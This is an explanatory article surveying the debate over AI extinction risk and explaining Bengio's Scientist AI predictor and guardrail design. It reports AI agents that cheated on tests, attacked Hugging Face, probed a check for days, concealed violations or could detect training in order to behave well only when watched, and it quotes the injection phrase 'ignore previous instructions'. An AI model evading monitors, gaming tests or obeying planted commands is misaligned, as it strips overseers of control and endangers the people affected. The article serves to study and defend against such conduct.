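
Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the education company Coursera, told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. He was also the sceptic in CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), which came out the same month. In 2023 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century.

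That is a tenth of the one-in-a-million level Bengio wants to reach. Ng could share Bengio's attitude to risk and still see no reason to slow down, because they disagree about how large the danger is.

Ng's estimate would make AI a tenth as dangerous as asteroids, which is hard to justify on current evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million, and astronomers can support such estimates by counting craters and tracking large asteroids. Nobody has comparable records for machines more capable than people, which also makes an estimate of 20 per cent hard to defend.

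Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, makes a more detailed objection in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He argues that even if machines became superintelligent, tried to take over and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would kill everyone, and he says he has never seen anyone do so with sophistication. Extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 80 million alive, some of them in very remote places.

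Yudkowsky's usual answer is that a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the winning moves but can predict the winner. This assumes the AI would be as far ahead of people as a grandmaster is of a beginner. Also, chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people now own all the power stations, factories and weapons. The comparison will fit better if people hand control of these things to AI.

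Marcus's argument is a good reason to be careful with the word "extinction", but it weakens Bengio's broader warning less, because an engineered pandemic or a permanent dictatorship would be terrible even if most people survived. Marcus also considers the concentration of power in AI companies highly dangerous.

Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, objects to the more specific claim that AI could destroy humanity within a few years. He considers such predictions irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so a slowdown in AI would hurt its business. But nobody has shown that current AI could destroy humanity. Bengio also hasn't predicted extinction by a particular date.

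Some descriptions of the summer's incidents did sound like science fiction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that three "secret AI civilizations" had risen and fallen inside OpenAI. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called this account dangerously misleading, though he agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. Marcus supports Seth in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). Seth and Marcus have a point, since "civilization" suggests lasting goals and a shared culture, while the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. But the agents did attack Hugging Face, however one describes them.

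### Would people and institutions get in the way?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the most complete alternative to Bengio's view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to bring major changes, but they reject the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species.

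Much of their argument concerns speed. Researchers may invent a method in months, but companies need longer to turn it into a reliable product, and hospitals, banks and ministries need longer still to reorganise their work around it. At each stage, people can notice a fault, refuse to buy the product or make a rule about it. The critics also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

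O'Reilly, a technology publisher, repeats Narayanan's 2025 example of how most people kept their old habits after better models became available. About a year after the first reasoning models came out, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of its paying users were using them on a typical day.

B. Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, made a similar argument in September 2026. He told Warrier (2026), in *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity*, that there was no "clean path from AI development to human extermination", because people have to make a long series of decisions before an AI system can do anything in the physical world.

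In an invented example, a disaster requires five bad decisions, each with a 20 per cent chance of happening. If the decisions are independent, the chance of all five is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But if a shared pressure, such as the fear of falling behind a rival, leads everyone to make the same mistake, the chance could be close to 20 per cent. The race that Bengio describes creates this kind of pressure.

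The Hugging Face attack also bypassed most of these decisions, because it happened during a test, before any hospital or bank had to choose whether to adopt the research model. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. Their argument about slow adoption also doesn't fit AI companies very well, since OpenAI's researchers came to rely heavily on agents within a few months.

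Kapoor and Narayanan still think most of their view has held up. The public learned of the agents' misbehaviour, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. If AI improves continuously, small failures like these should come before large ones and give people time to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan also think known methods of AI control (security measures that limit what an agent can do even if it misbehaves) would have prevented the attack. They would rather spend extra money on control than on alignment.

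*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong to Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is an ordinary tool or easy to control. Bengio's research suggests that if training teaches agents to conceal their violations, later failures may be harder to see than early ones, which would give people less warning than Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

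The events of 2026 have narrowed this disagreement more than any other. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan had warned readers not to change their view of AI because of one product release. After a series of incidents, they changed their own view, and now say that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how those companies govern themselves. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up, and Bengio is not.

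### Are the warnings marketing?

Ng thinks the AI industry stokes fear to get publicity and influence regulation. He told a US Senate forum in 2023 that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. A large company can afford licences and audits that would ruin a start-up. Fear may also attract investors, since a technology that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be very profitable. Marcus believes a decade of talk about doom has made the frontier companies richer and more powerful.

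LeCun also rejects the warnings. He told Forlini that they were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He thinks they frighten the public and hurt the industry.

There is now good evidence that many insiders believe what they say. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the companies he had worked for of gambling with people's lives, in a post that was viewed 150 million times. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, replied that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at over 10 per cent within the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Ng regards the wave of warnings that followed Coxon's resignation as a publicity campaign, but Constantin writes that The Next Web's reporting found imitation rather than coordination.

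The concern was also widespread before Coxon resigned. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Signing demanded little of them, because they asked for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, but such a warning would be an odd way to promote their products.

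Insiders who sincerely fear AI can still be wrong, and their companies can profit from that fear. Marcus accepts that many insiders believe the warnings, but doubts that their technical knowledge makes them experts on how the rest of the world works. The theory that the warnings are marketing fits Bengio badly, since he works for no AI company and tells governments not to believe the companies' excuses. It also doesn't explain every rule that companies support. For example, the California law that Amodei defended applies only to the largest developers, so it does little to keep out start-ups.

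### Do they distract from present harms?

Marcus also argues that AI is already causing harm and that the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. Legislators and journalists have limited time, so a parliament that spends months debating superintelligence may never regulate deepfakes or chatbots that reinforce people's delusions. These harms already have identifiable victims, while the worst disasters Bengio fears may never happen.

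Worrying about one danger doesn't always mean neglecting another, though. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and more than half thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality. Many remedies also overlap. A law requiring companies to report incidents, for example, can reveal both a chatbot that harms children and an agent that escapes its sandbox. But budgets are limited, so people still have to decide how to weigh a smaller, certain harm against a much larger, uncertain one. That decision depends on people's values as well as on evidence about AI.

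Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) describe a more specific distraction in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face attack. If investigators concentrate on the agents' "rogue" behaviour, they may overlook the managers who designed the test and chose its safeguards. The company could then use the investigators' findings in its defence.

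This is a good criticism of some of the language people use about AI, including Bengio's comparison of the agents with human criminals. OpenAI decided to run the test without several safeguards, and the agents can't be sued or fined for that. But Bengio does hold developers responsible for how they train their models. Judging by the number of investigations, fear of AI hasn't distracted officials from the company so far, and may have made them more interested in it.

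### Critics who think he is too hopeful

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training gives an AI goals that its developers didn't write and can't inspect. These goals are unlikely to match what people want. A superintelligence, they say, would pursue them with resources that people need to live, and people would get no second attempt. They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

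Bengio accepts much of this argument, including the part about unintended goals. But he is confident that LawZero's research can lead to safe AI, and he worries most about whether it will be ready in time. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, his optimism is dangerous because it may encourage people to think that a solution is near. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is similarly strict, holding that avoiding extinction requires stopping the race through global coordination among all relevant companies and governments.

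Marcus praises the book as a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of how AI would kill everyone unconvincing. The book's near certainty is also hard to justify. If the argument has four independent steps, each must be about 98.7 per cent likely for the conclusion to reach 95 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, the conclusion is only about 66 per cent likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who stress how much has to go right to avoid a disaster, could object to Ravindran multiplying the chances of the many decisions that have to go wrong before one happens. If survival requires four things to go right and each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of survival is only about 6 per cent. Neither calculation is reliable without some idea of how the steps depend on one another.

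The summer's incidents support the pessimists' claim that developers can't fully predict what training will produce, but they are weak evidence that AI will develop alien goals.

### Hinton and others who largely agree

Hinton is Bengio's best-known ally. Early in 2026, according to Warrier, he said he was "very sad" to have spent his life developing something now "extremely dangerous", and complained that people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough. His estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is close to Bengio's old one.

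Others became more worried during the year. Christiano said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Amodei warned on 12 September that agents working together could become able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies didn't put more time into safeguards, according to Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

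Amodei's warning is unusual because it has a date. If no agents come close to that ability by September 2027, sceptics will have good reason to trust such warnings less. Even then, Amodei could say that companies had added the safeguards in time, so somebody would need to test what the agents could do without those safeguards.

### What do AI researchers as a group think?

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This doesn't mean that more than half expect a catastrophe. A researcher who put the risk at 1 per cent might still want to slow down, while one who put it at 20 per cent might want to continue because of the possible benefits.

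The most quoted figures come from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. They invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven (2,778) took part. The survey had several questions about extinction. One, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

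Reporting only the median of 5 per cent makes the field sound much more united than it is, because the median is just the middle answer and doesn't show how far apart the others are. Suppose ten researchers give probabilities of 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 per cent. Their median is 5 per cent and their mean is 16.3, very close to the real results, but two of them see no danger and two think a catastrophe is at least as likely as not. In the actual survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

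Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has criticised the survey, which he declined to take after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from the perspective of people who already believed in AI doom. If other sceptics also declined, the results would overstate researchers' concern. Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings. But a low response rate could bias the results in either direction, since very worried researchers may also have been too busy or too doubtful of surveys to answer.

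Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the mean among AI researchers. People who attend a talk on existential risk are probably more worried about it than most.

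Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question as the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement is weak evidence for the figure because the models' answers are far from independent. The models learned from much of the same text, including many articles that quote people's estimates.

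Surveys show that Bengio isn't on the fringe of his field, but they can't settle how large the danger is, because researchers have no more experience of superintelligence than anyone else. Even the 2023 median estimate of 5 per cent is 50,000 times the one-in-a-million risk he would accept. Researchers disagreed then about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The support for slowing down in the latest survey suggests that opinion has since moved towards him, although the two surveys may have had different respondents and questions.

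## Could AI be built without goals of its own?

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Bengio thinks he knows how to build a very capable AI that people could trust. His design, Scientist AI, would estimate what is true and what is likely to happen, without goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues presented it as a research plan, without equations, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). They hoped it could speed up scientific research, check the actions of ordinary AI agents, and help people build superintelligence more safely. Seventeen months later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues worked out the mathematics of the design's central part in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

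### Predicting an agent without being one

A criminologist can know how burglars choose houses, and predict which house a particular burglar will try next, without wanting to break into any. Bengio wants AI to have this kind of knowledge. The July 2026 paper distinguishes honest predictions about what agents will do from predictions that an agent chooses, true or false, for their effect.

LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goals, and the means to act on the world. It wants Scientist AI to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

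The central part is the Predictor. Someone gives it a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", along with any relevant context, and it returns the probability that the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on its evidence and starting assumptions, and not on the effects those answers would have. By this definition, an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

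A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might help answer a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system combines them into an answer. People can read the statements, as they can a chatbot's chain of thought, but here the probabilities also have to be consistent. If the Predictor gives a plan a 90 per cent chance of disabling a fire alarm, and a 10 per cent chance that someone dies if the alarm is disabled, it can't consistently give the plan less than a 9 per cent chance of causing a death. Training penalises such contradictions, which should make it harder for the system to produce a reassuring explanation that doesn't support its answer.

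### Text as evidence

A chatbot's pretraining rewards it for predicting whatever people write, true or not. Before training Scientist AI, developers would run software that labels every item in the data, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. The software would record direct measurements, computed results and proven statements as facts. It would record nearly everything else as a "communication act", meaning that a particular source said a particular thing at a particular time.

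One of their examples is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The claim is false, but it did appear on the society's website in 2025, and the training data would record only that it appeared there. Expressions of goals would be treated the same way. The Predictor would try to explain a character's vow to survive at any cost, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue the speech.

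The Predictor would still have to estimate whether the claims are true. Whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that it is true among the possible reasons the source made it. The Predictor can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the source's assertion should change the probability that the claim is true.

In an invented example, a new drug has a 50 per cent chance of working. Its manufacturer would praise it 95 per cent of the time if it works and 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The overall chance of praise is therefore 87.5 per cent, and a model trained to imitate the manufacturer would praise the drug about that often. But after the manufacturer praises it, the chance that the drug works is only 54 per cent (0.475/0.875). The praise is weak evidence because the company would probably have offered it even if the drug didn't work. If an independent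 laboratory that is right 90 per cent of the time also finds that the drug works, the chance rises to 91 per cent.

A probability that takes all the evidence into account in this way is called a posterior. Scientist AI is trained to estimate the posterior for every question it might get, based on all its data.

The Predictor might not learn to judge truth, because outside mathematics and science most of its data would be things people said. Bengio and colleagues argue that a single fact can explain thousands of statements by different people in different languages, so the simplest account of the data will usually include the fact. This argument works well for the shape of the Earth but less well for a mistake that almost everyone shares, since a popular false belief can explain the same statements. Bengio and colleagues describe this part of their case as a set of premises that need testing.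 They also list requirements for the labelling software but give no algorithm for it.

### How could training ignore consequences?

Bengio blames the summer's cheating on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what its output achieves. The Predictor's training score instead measures how far its probabilities are from the posterior for a fixed set of data. The best possible score, zero, requires the two to match on every question. What happens after someone uses an answer must not affect the score, the adjustments to the parameters or the choice between saved versions of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training.

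The difference matters when a prediction can make itself come true. If a trusted AI announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A model rewarded for forecasts that come true could learn to make alarming ones. The Predictor would not be rewarded for causing a failure, because its training data would already be fixed.

The system could still predict the effects of its own announcement. Before releasing a forecast, it would look for one that would remain correct after everyone had heard it, and there may be several. Announcing a 5 per cent risk might keep depositors calm and the true risk at 5 per cent, while announcing 90 per cent might cause a panic that makes 90 per cent correct. A separate program, the scaffold, would then choose among these forecasts by a written rule that people could inspect, such as preferring the less harmful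 one.

Developers could easily break the training rule by accident. If a company released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts turned out best, it would be selecting for the consequences of those forecasts, and might choose a version that made its own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid this, but they allow developers to add what happened after a release to the data for a later Predictor, as ordinary records of events.

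Bengio and colleagues' formal definition of consequence-invariance doesn't exclude every kind of steering. In one example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast affects which way it goes. A Predictor that meets the definition can't pull the number towards 5 from both sides, because it has to treat 5 and −5 as mirror images. But it could pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They admit that the property is hard to test from outside, so anyone relying on it would need to inspect how the developers trained the system.

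### What have Bengio and his colleagues proved?

Training will never reach its target exactly, even if the target is right. It might produce a Predictor that is accurate on most questions but underestimates harm in the very cases where doing so would let a disaster happen. The main theorem in the July paper limits the chance of this.

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training scores. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. At every stage of training, the theorem says,

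chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million, the level of risk Bengio says he would accept. The proof takes only a few lines. Most of the difficulty lies in showing that *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

They expect *R* to be tiny because a large, deliberate-looking harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot gradually damage 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors independently had a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of them all occurring would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

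Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, *R* could be far larger. A single blind spot, such as a tendency to treat flattery as harmless, might cause all 10,000 errors. If one untrained Predictor in 1,000 had a blind spot that serious, *R* would be at least one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues accept in the paper's appendix that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors hardly affected the training score.

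The argument that *C* is small is more persuasive. Reinforcement learning can reward deception, but the Predictor's training contains no direct signal that favours dangerous versions. It could produce more of them only if some feature that improved accuracy also happened to make a Predictor dangerous. Researchers could search for such features in trained systems. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would disprove the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

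The theorem also measures danger against the best estimate the data allow, which may be wrong. If the data contained no evidence of a new hazard, even a perfect Predictor would miss it. The theorem doesn't cover accidental errors that aren't coordinated, or people who use accurate answers to do harm.

Readers who doubt the claim about *C* can still rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior and become as safe as the posterior. But this result does not establish how much computing power would be enough, or how safe the Predictor would be before then.

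### How would the guardrail work?

When an ordinary agent proposes an action, the Predictor would estimate the probability that the action will cause certain harms. The guardrail would block it if the estimate was above a limit people had set.

As an illustration, suppose an agent tidying a hospital's computers asks to delete a folder, and the guardrail considers three theories of the situation.

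| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are duplicates | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Some are originals, but backups exist | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Doctors are using them to treat patients | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The average chance of harm is 0.0059, so with a limit of 0.001, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A guardrail that relied only on the most likely theory would have allowed it, because the deletion is harmless under that theory.

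If the agent then investigated and established that no doctor was using the files, the third theory would drop out. The average would fall to 0.0009/0.99, or about 0.0009, and the guardrail would allow the deletion. Because the guardrail's caution comes from uncertainty, better information lets it approve more actions.

However, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. An agent that took 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.0009 chance of causing harm, would have about a 59 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and say developers must check or assume that the whole series of approved actions is safe enough. They suggest setting a limit on total risk that each action counts towards.

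The July paper's own rule differs slightly from the one in the illustration. It compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. For a probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the rule uses their logarithm. Raising the chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.0059 multiplies the odds by nearly six, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.5049 multiplies them by only 1.02. Both increases add 0.0049 to the chance of harm, but the rule treats the first as far more serious. It would therefore be most permissive in situations that were already dangerous, where an extra half a percentage point of risk could lead to just as many deaths.

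The rule also works only if withholding an answer is safe. That is a reasonable assumption for an agent that is about to delete files, but not for a system that adjusts a patient's ventilator. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that an agent would need a safe default action.

### From guardrail to safe agent

Companies build agents because customers want work done, and a system that only answers questions won't book a flight or repair a program. LawZero describes its research as a "multi-step pathway" in which the guardrail comes before safe advanced AI. In the design, a generator can propose ideas freely, but a neutral estimator must judge them.

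An agent built this way might start with a goal its users wrote down. The scaffold would get possible plans from the generator, and the Predictor would estimate each plan's chance of success and of harm. The scaffold would then discard plans that were too risky and carry out the best of the rest. The agent's goal would be in a program that people could read, whereas any unintended goals in today's agents are somewhere in a huge set of parameters, where nobody knows how to find them reliably.

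Bengio and colleagues haven't proved that such an agent would be safe. Their theorem covers only the Predictor, and they leave the agent's safety to future work. They also warn that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design tries to remove. An agent that learned from experience in the usual way would therefore lose the theorem's protection.

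Another difficulty is that an agent searching through many plans can find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 different harmful plans has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI's agents spent days during the summer looking for ways past a check, so a guardrail for such agents would have to withstand deliberate attack.

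The July paper's proof does not cover deliberate attacks, but the paper offers a partial defence against one kind. Attackers often hide a command such as "ignore previous instructions" in a web page, hoping that an AI system will obey it. Scientist AI would record that someone had written those words and would have no reason to follow them. This defence might not stop an attacker who corrupted the labelling software.

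### What has LawZero built so far?

There is no public evidence yet that Scientist AI works at the scale of a frontier model. The February 2025 paper is a plan, and the July 2026 paper reports no experiments. Bengio's confidence in the design comes mainly from theory.

LawZero's research page includes one experiment, which used ordinary language models. Researchers disturbed the activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text. The researchers either blanked out some of the activations at a chosen sentence or added random noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish blanking from noise.

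Developers sometimes blank out activations during training, so a model that notices this might tell it is in training. That would make it easier for a misaligned model to behave well only while developers were adjusting it. The experiment therefore supports Bengio's worries about current AI, but it doesn't test his alternative.

LawZero now has much more money for such tests. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. That figure is a maximum, although *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) describes the whole sum as secured. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

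The two governments had already named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation in a joint declaration they signed in February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that LawZero also won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. In July, LawZero (2026) said that Nvidia had donated computing resources that would be essential for training and testing the main components of Scientist AI at scale.

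These donors have interests of their own. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and Nvidia's chief executive rejects the extinction warnings that LawZero takes seriously. LawZero will find it harder to stay independent if it relies on two governments and a chip company. But none of them makes money by selling a frontier chatbot that LawZero's findings might discredit.

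### Could the predictor become an agent anyway?

Someone could ask the Predictor which command a skilled hacker would type next, run that command, report the result and ask again. The loop would behave much like a hacker, although the Predictor only answered questions. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use the Predictor as part of an agent, and say their guarantees don't prevent it.

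They answer that the goal would then come from the program running the loop, where an auditor could find it. The Predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions, so it can't store a secret plan and return to it later. This is a useful precaution, but a hidden tendency in the parameters would affect every answer even without a memory, and the program could include earlier questions in the context of the next one.

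Hidden tendencies are part of a broader problem that AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out internally. Bengio and colleagues think Scientist AI solves part of this problem because it has to express its reasoning in statements that people can read. They acknowledge that the network might also contain knowledge it can't put into words. Their defense against a hidden agent of that kind is the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare, so the doubts about *R* apply here too.

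The hacker example also involves a person who wants to do harm. Honesty doesn't protect against that, because an accurate answer about how to break into a network would help a criminal. The guardrail could withhold the answer, but it is a separate layer around the Predictor, which always answers. Anyone who stole both could use the Predictor without the guardrail.

### Can anyone define harm?

Someone has to decide which outcomes a guardrail should prevent, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A limit on deaths is fairly clear, but a rule against manipulation is much harder to apply because advertising, flattery and a doctor's encouragement all influence people.

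Bengio and his colleagues would let people describe the harm in ordinary language. The Predictor could then consider several interpretations and give each a probability, as it does with theories about a situation. If it gave a 20 per cent chance that "manipulation" covers a particular sales message, and the message would certainly be harmful in that sense, the estimated chance of harm would be 20 per cent, and the guardrail would probably block the message.

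This makes the system cautious about borderline cases, but could also make it very restrictive. Almost any action is harmful under some interpretation, and with a limit of one in 1,000, even an unlikely interpretation could be enough to block it. People would have to raise the limit or write more precise definitions, and either could let something dangerous through.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand determined attempts to exploit it "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think theirs can be imperfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the Predictor's training doesn't push it to exploit the definition. That is a good answer for the Predictor alone, but when the guardrail checks an agent trying to get its plans approved, the agent will favour whatever the definition fails to cover.

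### Would honesty make AI less capable?

If Scientist AI were much weaker than ordinary agents, companies would have little reason to use it. It might also fail as a guardrail, since it would have to understand plans made by systems more capable than itself.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the design does not require this sacrifice. The labelled data contain everything in the original text, along with information about who said it, so in principle the system could predict the next word as well as a language model with the same data and computing power. It could also search databases or run programs to improve its answers. More computing power should bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, which should make it both more accurate and safer. Bengio fears that more reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes agents better at evading their monitors.

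They haven't tested these claims. Companies have improved their agents partly by letting them try things and learn from the results. Scientist AI rules out much of this trial and error, although a component that chose which tools to use could learn from whether its choices made the Predictor more accurate. Nobody knows how much capability developers would lose by giving up the rest.

Checking every action would also take a lot of computation. No system can consider every possible theory of a situation, so the guardrail would have to sample them. If the guardrail in the hospital illustration drew 20 theories at random, in proportion to their probabilities, it would miss the most dangerous one about 82 per cent of the time and could easily approve the deletion. Reducing that to 1 per cent would take about 460 draws for a single action. The Explainer could reduce the computation by proposing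 the theories that matter most, but the guardrail's safety would then depend on the Explainer proposing the right ones.

### Will it be ready in time, and would anyone use it?

Bengio says he lacks time. LawZero secured its largest public funding about 18 months before OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. LawZero still has to build the labelling software, train a Predictor and test it at scale.

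It would be faster to take an existing language model and train it further on labelled data. Bengio and colleagues think experiments like this could show whether their approach makes AI safer and more accurate. But the full design doesn't start from an existing model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people and may have picked up their goals. LawZero could therefore have an approximate guardrail fairly soon, but the version its theorem describes would need training from scratch. An imperfect guardrail could still be useful. OpenAI ran its summer test without the automatic review of actions that it uses in its products, so even a modest check might have stopped some of the agents.

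A guardrail protects people only from agents whose operators choose to install it. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that some people might release self-preserving AI on purpose, because they underestimated the danger, hoped to profit, or wanted superintelligent machines to replace humanity. Scientist AI might help defenders predict what such an agent would do, but the agent wouldn't submit its plans for approval. A company that feared losing the race might also leave the guardrail out if it made its agents slower or more expensive. Even if LawZero makes a safe design available, only governments can require every developer to use one.

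## What does he want done, and how much of it has happened?

Bengio thinks the companies could slow down and adopt safer designs, but he doesn't want to rely on them to do so. He took his demands to governments on 23 September 2026, when he briefed the UN Security Council. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the session while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

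Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also spoke. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council "we could lose control of the future to AI". He also said laboratories in San Francisco shouldn't make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters. Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

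Bengio asked for much more. He wants developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. He also called for licences, compulsory reporting of security incidents, liability insurance and international agreements. A company can welcome common standards without changing much, but having to prove safety before training could stop it from building its next model.

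The governments disagreed. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against rival technology blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models. Open-source models fit badly with licensing, because a regulator can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

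Security Council resolutions can bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto one. As long as the US government holds to Kratsios's position, the Council can't impose any of Bengio's demands.

### How would a company prove that its AI is safe?

In his speech, Bengio compared frontier AI with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, where companies need official permission to operate. The nuclear comparison fits his two-stage test best, because American nuclear plants have traditionally needed one permit before construction and a separate licence before operation. An AI company would similarly apply before training a model, explaining how much computing power it would use, what abilities it expected and how it would isolate and monitor the model. It would apply again before release, with test results.

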